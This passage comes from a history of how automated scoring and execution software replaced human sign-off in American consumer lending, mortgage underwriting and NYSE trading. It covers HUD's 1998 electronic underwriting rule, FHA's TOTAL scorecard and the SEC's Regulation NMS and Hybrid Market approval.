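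Loan officers could override the scorecard by approving an applicant below the cut-off or refusing one above it. The frequency of these overrides is a fair measure of how much the officer's judgement still counted. Managers had reason to keep them rare, because a scorecard's predictions hold only if staff follow it, and an officer who makes exceptions for some applicants but not others may be discriminating.

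The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress widened in 1976, bars lenders from discriminating by sex, race, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which puts the act into effect, gives lenders much more freedom to consider age when they use a qualifying scorecard than when they rely on a loan officer's judgement. A scorecard qualifies as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it rests on a proper sample of past applicants and the lender keeps checking that it still predicts repayment. It may then use age directly, provided that it does not mark down applicants aged 62 or over. The regulation classes any other method, including a loan officer's opinion, as a "judgmental system". Lenders that refuse someone must be able to give specific reasons, and a low score does not count as one.

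Neither the act nor the regulation required a person to approve or refuse a loan, so no government had to repeal anything to end the loan officer's judgement, and no single event ended it. Each lender chose its own cut-off score and decided how many overrides to tolerate, mostly in internal policies that outsiders never saw. By the mid-1990s credit card and car lenders had long used scores, according to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*. Some of them presumably decided on a particular day to let the score settle ordinary cases, while others may have got there gradually by tightening the limit on overrides a little every year. Consumer lending fits the pattern of many small, separate changes better than the cockpit does, though this may be partly because lenders kept their decisions private. American law also did not treat the score itself as the decision,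 whereas the EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 Schufa judgment that a score can count as the decision in some circumstances.

### Copying the underwriter

Mortgage lenders were slower to adopt scoring, although much of an underwriter's work looked mechanical. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, describe how underwriters before 1990 applied "knockout rules". These rules set limits on figures such as the loan amount relative to the house's value, or the monthly payments relative to the borrower's income (the debt-to-income ratio). An application that met every limit was easy to approve. If an application narrowly missed a limit, the underwriter had to judge whether, for example, a large down payment made up for a low income.

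Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, began work in 1991 on software to do the same. It had run short of qualified underwriters during a refinancing boom, when falling interest rates led many homeowners to replace their mortgages, and it wanted each employee to handle more loans. The developers watched expert underwriters at work and wrote rules that reproduced their decisions. This was hard because underwriters did not go through a file step by step. "The process is intuitive rather than scientific," the developers wrote in 1995. Countrywide introduced the software, the Countrywide Loan Underwriting Expert System (CLUES), in 1993.

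CLUES was an attempt to automate the underwriter's judgement without changing it. Foote and colleagues point out that few mortgages default, so an individual underwriter sees too few failures to learn how much a strong credit history offsets a low income. Software that copies the underwriter's judgement has the same weakness.

Other firms built statistical models from the records of many loans. PMI, which insures lenders against default, had been developing a model since the 1980s that scored each application's risk from 1 to 100. The most influential model came from one of the two companies that dominated the market in which lenders sell their loans.

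### Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that Congress chartered to buy mortgages from lenders, who can then use the money to lend again. Their underwriting guidelines were the closest the industry had to a common standard, and many lenders followed them even for loans they meant to keep. Any outside requirement that a person assess an ordinary mortgage usually came from the two companies' terms for buying loans.

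Freddie Mac tested its automated underwriting system, Loan Prospector, with a group of lenders in 1994 and released it commercially on 14 February 1995. A lender or broker typed in details of the borrower, the loan and the property. Statistical models compared the application with the past performance of similar loans, and within minutes the system returned one of two answers for most ordinary applications. "Accept" meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan. "Caution" meant that a person had to underwrite it by hand, after which it might still qualify. Freddie Mac (2002) described Loan Prospector as the first statistically based automated underwriting service for home mortgages, but PMI had an earlier system, so the claim seems to hold only if "service" means one on general sale.

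Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter at about the same time. It mostly applied the company's existing manual guidelines, so lenders that adopted it reached much the same decisions faster. By around 1997 Fannie Mae had given it rules similar to Freddie Mac's. Two economists later used this difference in timing to separate the effect of automation from the effect of the new rules.

The new rules were much more generous about income. Manual guidelines generally kept the debt-to-income ratio below 36%, with some discretion. Lenders reported that Loan Prospector accepted ratios as high as 72%, at first only for borrowers with something to offset the risk, such as excellent credit or large savings. Freddie Mac's researchers had found that the ratio did little to predict default once a model included other facts about the borrower. Two of them, Peter Mahoney and Peter Zorn, gave the example of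 Louise Beyler of Gainesville, Georgia, who was self-employed and earned $19,000 a year. She wanted to buy a house for $105,500, with payments that would take nearly 45% of her income. Many lenders would have turned her down, but with automated underwriting she got approval in three days.

In July 1995 Freddie Mac also asked lenders to use credit scores when they underwrote by hand, and to examine applicants with poor scores most closely. Ann Schnare, a senior vice president, told American Banker that traditional guidelines had "some real truth in them" but could not weigh one factor against another or identify when several moderate risks added up to a serious one. Fannie Mae endorsed scoring in the same year. Underwriters who had once formed their own view from a credit history now started from a score, so their discretion was shrinking even in files that no automated system reviewed.

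### The rule of 29 May 1998

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures lenders against losses on mortgages. Under its Direct Endorsement programme, the lender's own underwriter approved each loan for insurance. The regulation required the underwriter to certify, on a government form, that he or she had personally reviewed the property appraisal and the borrower's credit application, including the calculations on the worksheets.

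HUD's *Single Family Mortgage Insurance; Electronic Underwriting* (1998) added an exception to that sentence. If the lender used an FHA-approved automated underwriting system, and the system rated the application an acceptable risk, the underwriter "shall not be required to certify" a personal review of the credit application. Art Agnos, HUD's acting head of housing, signed the rule on 29 April, and it took effect on 29 June.

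FHA itself decided which systems to approve and what score counted as an "accept", and it agreed with each vendor on which parts of the application the software could assess. The lender still had to vouch for the data's accuracy and the borrower's eligibility, and an underwriter still had to review the property.

HUD normally invites comments on a proposed rule before it takes effect. It published this one as an interim rule and invited comments afterwards, saying that waiting would be unnecessary and against the public interest. HUD argued that a delay would keep lenders from the savings that automation offered, and that no applicant could lose by the change because anyone the software did not accept would get a manual review. It also stressed that the rule did not require anyone to use the software, so any economic effect would come from lenders' own choices. HUD thought lenders might move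 their underwriters from easy files to difficult ones and end up approving more people.

In its argument about applicants, HUD considered the harm of mistakenly refusing a loan but did not discuss the harm of mistakenly approving one. An applicant with a manageable income gains nothing from a manual review that would have ended in approval anyway. But a borrower whom the software wrongly accepts may lose a house, and the insurance fund bears the lender's loss.

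One person replied, whom HUD's *Single Family Mortgage Insurance; Electronic Underwriting* (2000) identifies only as a Direct Endorsement underwriter. The underwriter thought it prudent to keep requiring "a qualified person to sign off on each loan", and argued that someone had to make sure that information such as a builder's certificate for a new house was sound, and to judge whether a house needed repairs. The underwriter also objected to what Freddie Mac charged for access to Loan Prospector, the first system FHA had approved.

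HUD answered that a person would still sign. Before FHA insured the loan, the lender had to submit a form that held it accountable for the data, and it could choose the underwriter as the signatory. An underwriter would also still review the property, including any repairs. The rule would end only the mandatory review of the borrower's credit and ability to repay. HUD expected competition to deal with the fees, since it had by then also approved Desktop Underwriter and PMI's system. It made the rule final without change on 10 October 2000.

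HUD addressed the commenter's examples but not the general point. Nobody explained why a qualified person should or should not look at the borrower's finances as a whole before the government insured the loan. Even so, the exchange is unusually clear evidence against the gradual view, because HUD considered a request, in almost those words, to keep the human check and declined it in print.

### Approval by software, refusal by a person

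Three years later HUD replaced the private companies' scoring formulas with its own, under terms set out in *FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard* (2003). TOTAL, short for "Technology Open To Approved Lenders", is an equation that runs inside an automated underwriting system and estimates how likely the borrower is to default. Lenders could still use Loan Prospector or Desktop Underwriter, but for FHA loans those systems would have to use the government's formula.

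In explaining the urgency, HUD disclosed that the private scorecards of the previous five years had used data on FHA borrowers, but that their algorithms were "known only to the developers and not to FHA". FHA had therefore set the passing score without knowing how the scores were calculated. It had full formal control over the systems that stood in for underwriters, but how much effective control it had is doubtful, since it could track how accepted loans performed but could not inspect the reasons for accepting them. TOTAL returned this control to the agency, though not to the underwriters, and HUD forbade lenders and vendors to reverse-engineer the formula.

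The 2003 rule made lenders "solely responsible for the underwriting decision" and described the scorecard as a tool that did not replace their own consideration of risk. It also barred them from rejecting anyone based on the score. When TOTAL returned "refer", the lender had to underwrite the application in full by hand. When it returned an acceptable result, the 1998 exception still applied, so no underwriter had to certify a review of the borrower's credit.

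This meant that software could approve an application without a person's review but could not refuse one. The arrangement protects applicants from wrongful refusal by software, the injustice they would be most likely to notice and complain about, and it suited an agency that wanted to widen access to mortgages and discourage discrimination. It does much less to catch bad loans. An underwriter who read every file could stop a loan that looked sound on paper but was not. After 1998, underwriters were required to review credit only on applications the software had already flagged, where their main contribution was to approve loans that the software had not.

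Every Direct Endorsement underwriter had an identification number in FHA's computer system, which went on the form that approved the loan. Under FHA's user guide to the TOTAL scorecard, the lender instead entered the scorecard's own identifier, ZFHA, for an accepted application. The lender could also list ZFHA "as the underwriter" on the credit worksheet when the software approved the borrower's credit but found some other obstacle to insurance, such as too large a loan. In that case, a person had to explain in writing how the lender had resolved the problem.

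After an application received an "accept", the lender had to run it through the system again if the borrower's income or savings fell, if a borrower joined or left the application, or if the price of the house changed. Staff also had to downgrade an "accept" to a "refer" and give the file to an underwriter if certain facts came to light during processing. People therefore still did a good deal of checking, but they were looking for listed conditions and errors in the data, and nobody had to judge whether the loan made sense.

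Lenders also had an incentive to rely on the software, because accepted applications needed less documentation. For example, a borrower with an "accept" could in some cases prove two years of employment with a current employer's confirmation and a signed tax form, while a borrower with a "refer" needed further records for both years.

According to HUD's current description, *TOTAL Scorecard*, lenders must score nearly every new FHA mortgage, with exceptions for streamlined refinancing and for buyers who take over an existing loan. The software was optional in 1998 and 2003. Lenders must now use it, but they can omit the underwriter's credit review for accepted loans. The same page states that lenders may neither accept nor deny a loan solely on TOTAL's assessment, and that FHA will generally insure an accepted loan without a manual underwriting review. These statements can both be true because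 the lender must still check the property, the data and the borrower's eligibility, although the first suggests a larger human role than the second leaves.

### How quickly lenders stopped reading the files

HUD's rule came midway through lenders' move to automated underwriting. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2025, revised May 2026) that lenders in the wider mortgage market put less than a quarter of eligible loans through Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system in the first half of 1997. Usage jumped in 1998, when another refinancing boom brought more applications than underwriters could handle. By Freddie Mac's own count, its Loan Prospector system evaluated 528,809 loans in 1997, 2.07 million in 1998 and 7.38 million in 2001.

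The systems did not clearly save early adopters money. An approval from Loan Prospector cost around $400 in late 1995, and lenders also had to pay for equipment and training. "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective," a representative of one early user, InterFirst, said in 1997. Neither Fannie Mae, which ran Desktop Underwriter, nor Freddie Mac, which ran Loan Prospector, would honour the other system's decisions, so a lender that wanted to compare their offers had to pay both. Many lenders waited. The refinancing boom apparently persuaded them to adopt the software, because it could handle a sudden rush of applications and they could not hire and train underwriters fast enough.

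By 2002, about two-thirds of all home mortgages went through automated systems, according to *Automated Underwriting: Ten Years Later*, a 2006 post on the blog Credit Slips. This isn't directly comparable with the matching figure for 2023, because the sources measured different things.

| Period | Share of loans | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 1997 | Under a quarter | Eligible loans processed with Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system |
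| 2002 | About two-thirds | All home mortgages, including those processed with lenders' own systems |
| 2023 | About two-thirds | New mortgages underwritten with Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system |

These figures don't show how many loans no person reviewed, because lenders sent many of the applications they ran through the systems to an underwriter, and some lenders also reviewed accepted files. The number of files that required human review depended on how often the software returned "accept", and that rate changed a great deal.

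In *Automated Underwriting*, a draft by Freddie Mac staff, Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003) ran applications from 2002 through successive versions of Loan Prospector. The 1995 version would have accepted about 52% of applications from low- and moderate-income households, while the 2002 version accepted 83%. The share of these applications that needed a human underwriter therefore fell from nearly half to about a sixth, although the rule about when a person had to look did not change. Freddie Mac presented each new version as an improvement in prediction and a gain for borrowers, which it may well have been. Each new version also reduced human review, but there is no sign that anyone made a separate decision to reduce it.

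### Whether the underwriters had been any good

How much the loss of human review mattered depends partly on how well underwriters had judged loans. Gates and colleagues examined nearly 1,000 loans from 1993 and 1994 that Freddie Mac had bought through an affordable housing scheme. Human underwriters had classed each loan as "accept" or "caution". The researchers applied Loan Prospector's 1995 model to the same files and checked which borrowers later fell at least 90 days behind on their payments. In the table, 1.00 is the average rate of falling that far behind for the whole group.

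| Software's verdict | Underwriter's verdict | Share of loans | Relative delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 21% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Caution | 28% | 1.52 |
| Caution | Accept | 28% | 1.75 |

Where the software and the underwriters disagreed, the software was right far more often. The figures also imply that the underwriters' verdicts had no predictive value in this sample. Averaged across both of the software's verdicts, the loans the underwriters had accepted went wrong at 1.03 times the overall rate, and the loans they had doubted went wrong at 0.96 times that rate.

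This is a small study of one lender's loans by the company that sold the software. It includes only loans that were granted, so it cannot measure how many bad loans underwriters prevented by refusing applicants. A "caution" loan that still went ahead probably had something in its favour that the label missed. Still, the result agrees with what Foote and colleagues say about people seeing too few defaults to learn from, and it makes HUD's decision easier to defend. On this evidence, an underwriter's general opinion of a borrower was a weak safeguard. The study did not test whether underwriters could spot a forged payslip, and software cannot detect false data that looks plausible.

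### What changed besides speed

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan studied how automated underwriting affected lending and house prices. Because lenders that adopt new software early may differ from others in other ways, they compared early adopters with each other. Nine lenders began with Loan Prospector, which had new statistical rules, and seventeen with Desktop Underwriter, which at first applied the old rules. Lenders chose mainly according to which company they already sold their loans to. Subtracting the change among Desktop Underwriter's users from the change among Loan Prospector's users should therefore remove the effect of automation alone and leave the effect of the new rules.

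The mortgage data did not record debt-to-income ratios, so the researchers counted loans larger than two and a half times the borrower's annual income. At 1995 interest rates, a household that borrowed one year's income spent about 11% of its income on mortgage payments, property tax and insurance. A loan of 2.5 times income therefore took 27.5%, and other debt payments of 8.5% would bring the household to the traditional limit of 36%.

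The new rules raised the share of such large loans by about two percentage points from a base of 22%, an increase of roughly 10%. Borrowers at all income levels took part. House prices also rose, by an extra 1.8% by 1996 in postal districts where the market share of Loan Prospector's first users was one standard deviation (4.4 percentage points) higher. Prices in these districts had not been diverging beforehand, and similar lenders that had adopted neither system showed no such effect.

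Faster decisions made less difference than their promoters had expected. Loan Prospector could produce a decision in minutes, but its users took only about four days less than comparable lenders to go from application to closing, so most of the wait for a mortgage evidently had little to do with the underwriter. Its users refused applications eleven days sooner than those lenders did.

These estimates have changed between versions of the paper. The December 2025 version of *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* put the increase in large loans at 17% and the time saved at about two days, and reported that the effect on prices had grown to 3.9% by 2000. The revision compares loans more narrowly, ends its main analysis in 1996 and treats the later growth as only suggestive. The direction of the results is the same in both versions, but their size depends on choices that reasonable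 economists could make differently.

Foote and colleagues agree that the technology let people borrow more relative to their incomes in the 1990s. They think it mainly helped people with low current incomes but good prospects, especially young graduates, whose home ownership rate rose. In the 2000s boom, mortgages grew by similar proportions at every income level, which they attribute to a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising. The Boston Fed's summary of *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* states flatly that looser lending requirements did not contribute to the rapid rise in house prices, and that larger mortgages were a result of that rise.

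The disagreement is about where and when an effect on prices should appear. If relaxed income limits helped mainly poorer borrowers, prices should have risen most in poorer areas soon after 1995, and they did not. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that the limits had restrained people across the income range and that most lenders adopted the systems only gradually, so the rise should have been neither concentrated in poorer areas nor immediate. Their local comparison is the better evidence for the mid-1990s. Their national estimate, that the systems account for a 16% rise in house prices between 1993 and 2005, is much weaker because it assumes that thousands of later adopters had the same effect as the first few.

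Both papers support the narrower conclusion that when lenders replaced the underwriter's review with Loan Prospector, they also replaced the standard that the underwriter had applied. They then made different loans, whereas airlines that dropped the flight engineer still flew the same routes. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also found that house prices in different counties moved more closely together when lenders in both used Loan Prospector. An error in a single formula affects every lender that uses it, and a revision reaches them all at once, whereas hundreds of underwriters make different mistakes.

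### Who could have kept the review

For ordinary mortgages, the requirement for an underwriter's review arguably ended in February 1995, when Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector. Freddie Mac knowingly chose to allow lenders to sell it loans based on the software's assessment. Lenders could still underwrite by hand under the published guidelines.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac rewarded lenders for using their underwriting software. In *Mortgage Automation Threat*, Ron Feldman (1996) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis explained that the two companies waived certain financial commitments they normally demanded from lenders if their own software had underwritten the loan. Fannie Mae also gave discounts and rebates. Rival software makers could not match this because none of them bought most of the country's standard mortgages. Later, the two companies would buy some loans only if their proprietary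 systems had accepted them. A lender that insisted on a person's judgement would thus have had higher costs and fewer loans it could sell. This is close to a case of competition removing a human check, except that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had set the terms of the competition.

HUD was freer than lenders to refuse, because it did not face competition as they did and its regulation already required a person's sign-off. It could also have changed its mind later, as it showed when it withdrew approval from the private scorecards, but it replaced them with a different formula and left the underwriter's review optional. Until June 1998 every FHA lender needed the underwriter's certificate, so HUD was not just recognising existing practice. The 1998 rule is the clearest example in this history of a deliberate decision to end sign-off that can be traced to a specific date and decision-maker.

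The later changes are harder to attribute to anyone. Freddie Mac raised its acceptance rate from version to version, and HUD made scoring compulsory for nearly all new FHA loans. People kept the formal power to approve borrowers whom software had turned away, but recent evidence suggests that lenders do not always use it. García and Garriga (2026), in *Algorithms as Shadow Regulation*, studied 30 million applications to buy a home and found that the refusal rate jumps by 7.5 percentage points where the debt-to-income ratio reaches 50%. The jump occurs with Fannie Mae's software and not with Freddie Mac's, so it can hardly reflect a sudden change in the borrowers. They attribute it to lenders' access to the market for selling loans, and estimate that it pushes 40,000 households a year into more expensive borrowing.

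## How stock exchanges moved from the trading floor to automatic execution, 1971 to 2007

HUD let lenders skip human review without requiring them to. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, put much more pressure on exchanges. It adopted a rule under which other markets had to respect an exchange's price only if a computer would trade at it without anyone stepping in. People on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) still handled almost nine-tenths of its volume that year. By early 2007 the exchange had opened automatic execution, the matching of buy and sell orders by computer, to orders of any size in nearly all its stocks.

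### The broker and the specialist

An investor who wanted to trade on the NYSE gave the order to a brokerage firm, which telephoned or wired it to a booth on the trading floor. A floor broker carried it to the post where that stock traded and joined a crowd of other brokers. Each stock had one specialist, a dealer who ran its auction. The specialist announced the best bid (the highest price anyone would pay) and the best offer (the lowest price anyone would accept), kept a book of customers' orders with price limits, and matched those orders with brokers in the crowd. When too few buyers or sellers turned up, the specialist had to trade with the specialist firm's own money to steady the price. Otherwise, specialists were supposed to let the public's orders trade with each other.

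Suppose the best bid for a stock is $40.00, the best offer is $40.10, and a broker has 5,000 shares to sell. The broker could sell at $40.00 immediately, or ask the other traders on the floor and perhaps find someone willing to pay $40.05. The broker could also sell 500 shares, hold the rest for an hour to avoid pushing the price down, and telephone the customer if the market turned.

The specialist could also slow trading when a large order might move the price sharply. To do this, the specialist would "gap" the quotation, publishing a wide spread between bid and offer to attract traders on the other side. The imbalance had to be at least 10,000 shares or $200,000, and the specialist had to consult floor officials, according to the SEC's later order approving the exchange's automation, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2006).

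The broker and the specialist could both delay a valid order and ask questions, though neither had a general right to refuse it. They also had their own reasons to do so. Specialists saw orders before anyone else, and in March 2004 five specialist firms agreed to pay more than $240 million to settle charges that they had traded ahead of their customers. Investors who wanted the floor automated were partly trying to escape this discretion.

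### Matching by price and time

An electronic order book replaces the auction with a sorting rule. The computer ranks the orders to sell from the lowest price to the highest, and puts the earliest first where prices are equal. It ranks orders to buy in the same way, starting from the highest price. Suppose a book holds three orders to sell:

| Seller | Time of arrival | Shares | Lowest acceptable price |
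|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10:00:01 | 300 | $20.02 |
| Ben | 10:00:03 | 500 | $20.01 |
| Carl | 10:00:05 | 400 | $20.01 |

An order arrives to buy 1,000 shares at up to $20.02. The computer takes Ben's 500 shares first, because his price is lower than Ana's and he came before Carl. It then takes Carl's 400 and 100 of Ana's, which leaves her with 200 for sale. The buyer pays $20,011 in total. If the buyer had set a limit of $20.01, the computer would have bought 900 shares and listed the remaining 100 as a bid at that price.

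The program would fill the order for 1,000 shares even if the buyer had meant to type 100. It needs only a price, a quantity and a time, and at no point does a person review whether the order makes sense. An exchange can build such checks into the software, but someone has to think of them beforehand.

### Screens, wires and small orders, 1971 to 2003

Nasdaq opened in February 1971 as a network of screens that displayed dealers' prices for stocks not listed on any exchange. Dealers still agreed each trade by telephone. In 1976 the NYSE introduced its Designated Order Turnaround system (DOT), which sent small orders electronically to the specialist's post. These orders no longer went through a floor broker, but the specialist still had to execute them.

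Nasdaq went further in December 1984 with its Small Order Execution System, which automatically filled customers' small orders at the best displayed price. Dealers could choose whether to take part. During the crash of October 1987, many of them stopped answering their telephones, and many small investors could not reach anyone to trade with. In 1988 Nasdaq's parent body required dealers in its larger stocks to use the system for orders of up to 1,000 shares. Those dealers could no longer protect themselves at their customers' expense by delaying these trades.

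The SEC's Regulation ATS, adopted in December 1998, permitted electronic trading systems to either register as exchanges or operate as brokers under extra conditions. The SEC estimated that such systems, the best known of which were Instinet and Island, already handled more than 20% of orders in Nasdaq stocks, so the rule also confirmed a practice that was well under way. Their share in exchange-listed stocks was only about 4%.

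The NYSE had its own automatic system, Direct+, which the SEC approved as a one-year trial in December 2000 and renewed five times. The system was deliberately limited. For ordinary stocks, it accepted only orders with a price limit, for no more than 1,099 shares, and the sender had to request automatic execution. Orders for the same account had to be at least 30 seconds apart. The system was unavailable in the last minute of trading, when the execution price would be more than five cents from the last trade, or when the published quotation was for only 100 shares. A specialist could therefore turn it off for a stock by quoting 100 shares.

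In early 2003, the exchange automated another manual task, publishing the best bid and offer. Specialists had done this by hand, and the exchange switched one group of stocks at a time to quotes that updated automatically whenever the order book changed. Hendershott used the change to study algorithmic trading in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity* and found that the gap between bid and offer narrowed, particularly for large companies.

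Each of these steps took a little work away from someone on the floor, which looks like the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But people on the floor still had control. In 2005, 29 years after DOT began, Direct+ accounted for 11.4% of the exchange's volume, and people handled nearly all the rest.

### A rule for fast markets

This was partly because regulation protected the floor. Congress had told the SEC in 1975 to build a national market system, and the exchanges had linked their floors through a network called the Intermarket Trading System. Under its terms, a market was not supposed to trade at a worse price than another exchange was showing. The terms treated a price at which a computer would execute immediately the same as one that a specialist might take 15 seconds to confirm.

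If the NYSE floor offered a stock at $30.00 and an electronic market offered it at $30.01, a buyer's order had to go to the floor for the better price and wait. The floor's offer could disappear during the wait, and by then the offer at $30.01 might be gone too. Electronic markets complained that this requirement stopped them from competing on speed.

Rule 611 of Regulation NMS, the Order Protection Rule, kept the principle but narrowed it. Exchanges and other trading venues must have procedures to prevent trades at prices worse than the best protected quotation elsewhere, and only an automated quotation can be protected. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016) sets out the definition. An automated quotation is one that:

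1. lets the sender mark an incoming order "immediate-or-cancel", meaning that the market should fill what it can now and cancel the rest;
2. immediately and automatically executes such an order against the displayed quotation, up to the quotation's full size;
3. immediately and automatically cancels any part left over, without sending it to another market;
4. immediately and automatically tells the sender what happened;
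5. immediately and automatically updates the display when the quotation's material terms change.

Every other quotation is "manual". The SEC explained in 2005 that "automatically" ruled out quotations for which the exchange allowed "any human intervention after the time an order is received" to determine what happened to the order. A quotation would still have failed the test if a specialist had reviewed and approved every incoming order within half a second.

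The SEC was less strict about time. Some commenters wanted a limit as short as 250 milliseconds, but the SEC set no figure in the definition. It let other markets bypass an exchange that repeatedly failed to respond within one second. It also banned deliberate delays, but in 2016, after a new exchange, IEX, applied to hold incoming orders for 350 microseconds, it decided to allow delays too short to matter. It left the bar on human discretion in place. The definition is still in the federal regulations, according to eCFR, the government's online edition.

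In its release adopting Regulation NMS, the SEC (2005) said the rule was meant mainly to give investors confidence that they would get the best price and to lower trading costs, rather than to speed up trading. It reported that about one trade in 40 took place at a price worse than the best on display, or some 98,000 trades a day in Nasdaq stocks alone. Trading costs were estimated to take between $30 billion and more than $100 billion a year from investors' savings. The SEC said it would side with long-term investors when their interests conflicted with those of short-term traders.

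But the SEC knew how the rule would affect human handling of trades on exchange floors. In a footnote to the release, it listed "much greater speed of execution" in exchange-listed stocks as a primary effect, and compared a one-second response in an automated market with 15 seconds in a manual one. By then it had held a public hearing with more than 30 panellists and received over 2,200 comments on two versions of the proposal.

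### The Hybrid Market

On 9 February 2004, the NYSE applied to expand Direct+, about two weeks before the SEC formally proposed Regulation NMS. The exchange said customers had asked for more electronic access. It amended the application repeatedly over the next two years, partly to fit the new rule. The SEC approved the resulting system, the Hybrid Market, on 22 March 2006.

In its approval order, the SEC wrote that the exchange might change from a floor auction to a "predominantly electronic market with limited human intervention". The most important change was that automatic execution, which senders previously had to request, became the default. The computer would now execute any order with a price limit that it could fill at once, whatever its size. Customers could still send orders to the auction in the hope of a better price, but if nobody on the floor had filled such an order within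 15 seconds, the computer would normally do so.

The exchange planned five phases:

| Phase | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Floor brokers and specialists could place orders in electronic files; the old limits on Direct+ remained |
| 2 | Specialists' algorithms could quote and trade |
| 3 | The 1,099-share and 30-second limits ended, and automatic execution ran until the close |
| 4 | Orders could "sweep" through several price levels, with automatic pauses if the price moved too far |
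| 5 | New trade-reporting software, intended to end suspensions of automatic execution |

The first phase began as a trial in 168 securities in December 2005 and changed little about who executed trades. Electronic trading stood at 15% when the phase ended, although the average time to complete an order had fallen from 14 seconds to 9, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Hybrid Shrinks Turnaround Time*. On 5 December 2006 the NYSE Group (2006) announced final approval to extend the third phase, the one that mattered for human sign-off, to every eligible stock. It would add 399 securities the next day and expected to finish in early January.

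The plan kept people involved when prices moved quickly. If a trade would take a stock's price outside a set range, automatic execution stopped and the manual auction took over. The price could move by up to 25 cents or 1%, whichever was greater, within 30 seconds. For example, if a stock had traded between $19.92 and $20.15 in the past 30 seconds, it could trade automatically at any price from $19.90 to $20.17. Outside that range, the specialist and the crowd could step in, but automatic execution usually resumed within ten seconds. Stocks priced at $300 or more stayed in the manual auction.

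Specialists lost most of their power to turn off automatic execution. They could now do so only by gapping the quotation or by reporting a very large trade by hand. Whenever automatic execution stopped, the exchange's quotation lost its protection under Rule 611, so other markets could ignore it. The SEC noted that this might encourage the exchange to keep interruptions rare and short.

The people on the floor became, to some extent, supervisors of software. A specialist could switch the firm's algorithm on or off and adjust its settings, but could not stop a message it had already sent. Floor brokers could leave orders in an electronic file only while they stood near the stock's trading post, and had to cancel them if they walked away for any reason other than to recharge their handheld computers. The rule kept brokers near the post even though the computer could fill their orders without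 further action from them.

### Terms published with the approval

The SEC received 43 comment letters on the plan. Large investors mostly wanted more automation, and some thought the exchange had not gone far enough. A group of independent floor brokers feared that the exchange would eventually abolish the auction, which would hurt investors who relied on face-to-face bargaining. Others objected that specialists' algorithms would have access to incoming orders before anyone else.

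The procedure also drew a complaint, because the SEC published three of the amendments for comment only in the order that approved them. The exchange had filed one of these in September 2005 and another eight days before the approval. The three amendments set, among other things, how many shares a specialist had to display before an algorithm could step in with a slightly better price, and when automatic execution would stop. One critic found two of them before they were published and wrote to the SEC about them. Others apparently waited for official publication and lost their chance to influence the decision. On the day of the approval, exchange executives told SEC staff by telephone that they would later issue guidance on how specialists should obey the limits on their own trading.

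The complaint was fair, because specialists' privileges were among the most disputed parts of the plan and the public should have seen the final terms first. But the end of the size limit was not one of the late changes, so anyone who wanted people to keep handling large orders had already had the chance to say so.

### Faster trades, wider spreads

Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, examined how the Hybrid Market affected trading. The exchange switched its stocks over in batches, so researchers can compare stocks that had switched with stocks that had not, which helps to separate the effect of automation from that of other events. The time needed to execute a market order, which accepts the best available price, fell from ten seconds to less than one.

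Immediate trading became more expensive because the gap between bid and offer widened. Hendershott and Moulton attribute this to adverse selection, the risk of trading with someone who knows more. Suppose a dealer offers shares at $50 just before good news arrives. On a slow floor, the dealer might have time to raise the price before a better-informed buyer could trade. In a fast market, the buyer may trade before the dealer can react, so dealers widen the gap to cover their losses.

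Prices also strayed less from the value implied by the available information. Investors as a whole gain from that, while those in a hurry to trade pay more. The higher cost fits poorly with the SEC's hope of lower trading costs, although Hendershott and Moulton studied one exchange's redesign, not Regulation NMS as a whole. Automating quotation in 2003 had narrowed spreads, so automating the display of prices evidently had a different effect from automating the trade itself.

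### Engineers and rival venues

Sociologists who have studied the same period give the SEC's decisions a smaller role. In *Automating Finance* (2019), Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra follows the engineers who built the systems that exchanges came to depend on, many of whom had little standing among the traders. They often began with dull problems such as settling trades and distributing prices, and each system made the next one easier to build. The London Stock Exchange kept its floor open when it introduced screen-based quotations in October 1986, but dealers left for their offices within months without being ordered to.

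Donald MacKenzie puts more weight on competition between trading venues in *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021). Island, an electronic order book that programmers built in the 1990s, was fast and cheap to use. Fast traders brought it business and drew other customers, so older venues had to copy its technology or lose trade. MacKenzie also says SEC rules helped systems like Island compete with established dealers.

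Both histories show, as the rulebook cannot, that the SEC could define automated quotations in 2005 only because engineers had already built markets that produced them and rivals had already shown that investors would use them. The date still matters, because the technology had existed for years while the New York floor kept most of its business.

The NYSE also had some choice about how to automate. In *Blended Automation*, a study of the exchange between 2003 and 2012, Beunza and Millo (2015) use the title phrase for a design that preserves a market's social structure. They argue that this design made the exchange more resilient in the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Like record-playback in Noble's history of machine tools, the design suggests that engineers could have automated the work in more than one way, although the NYSE's design,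 unlike record-playback, went into use.

### Whether the rule compelled the change

Regulation NMS rewarded the way electronic markets already traded, so it required little change from them. The NYSE still had most of the change to make, since only 11.4% of its volume was executed automatically in 2005.

No provision required the exchange to automate. It could have kept its specialists and their 15-second responses, but other markets could then have traded without regard to its prices. Whether it was effectively forced to automate depends on how much business it would have lost by not doing so. By the SEC's later figures, the exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79% in January 2005 to 25% in October 2009, even though it had automated. It would presumably have lost more if its floor had stayed slow.

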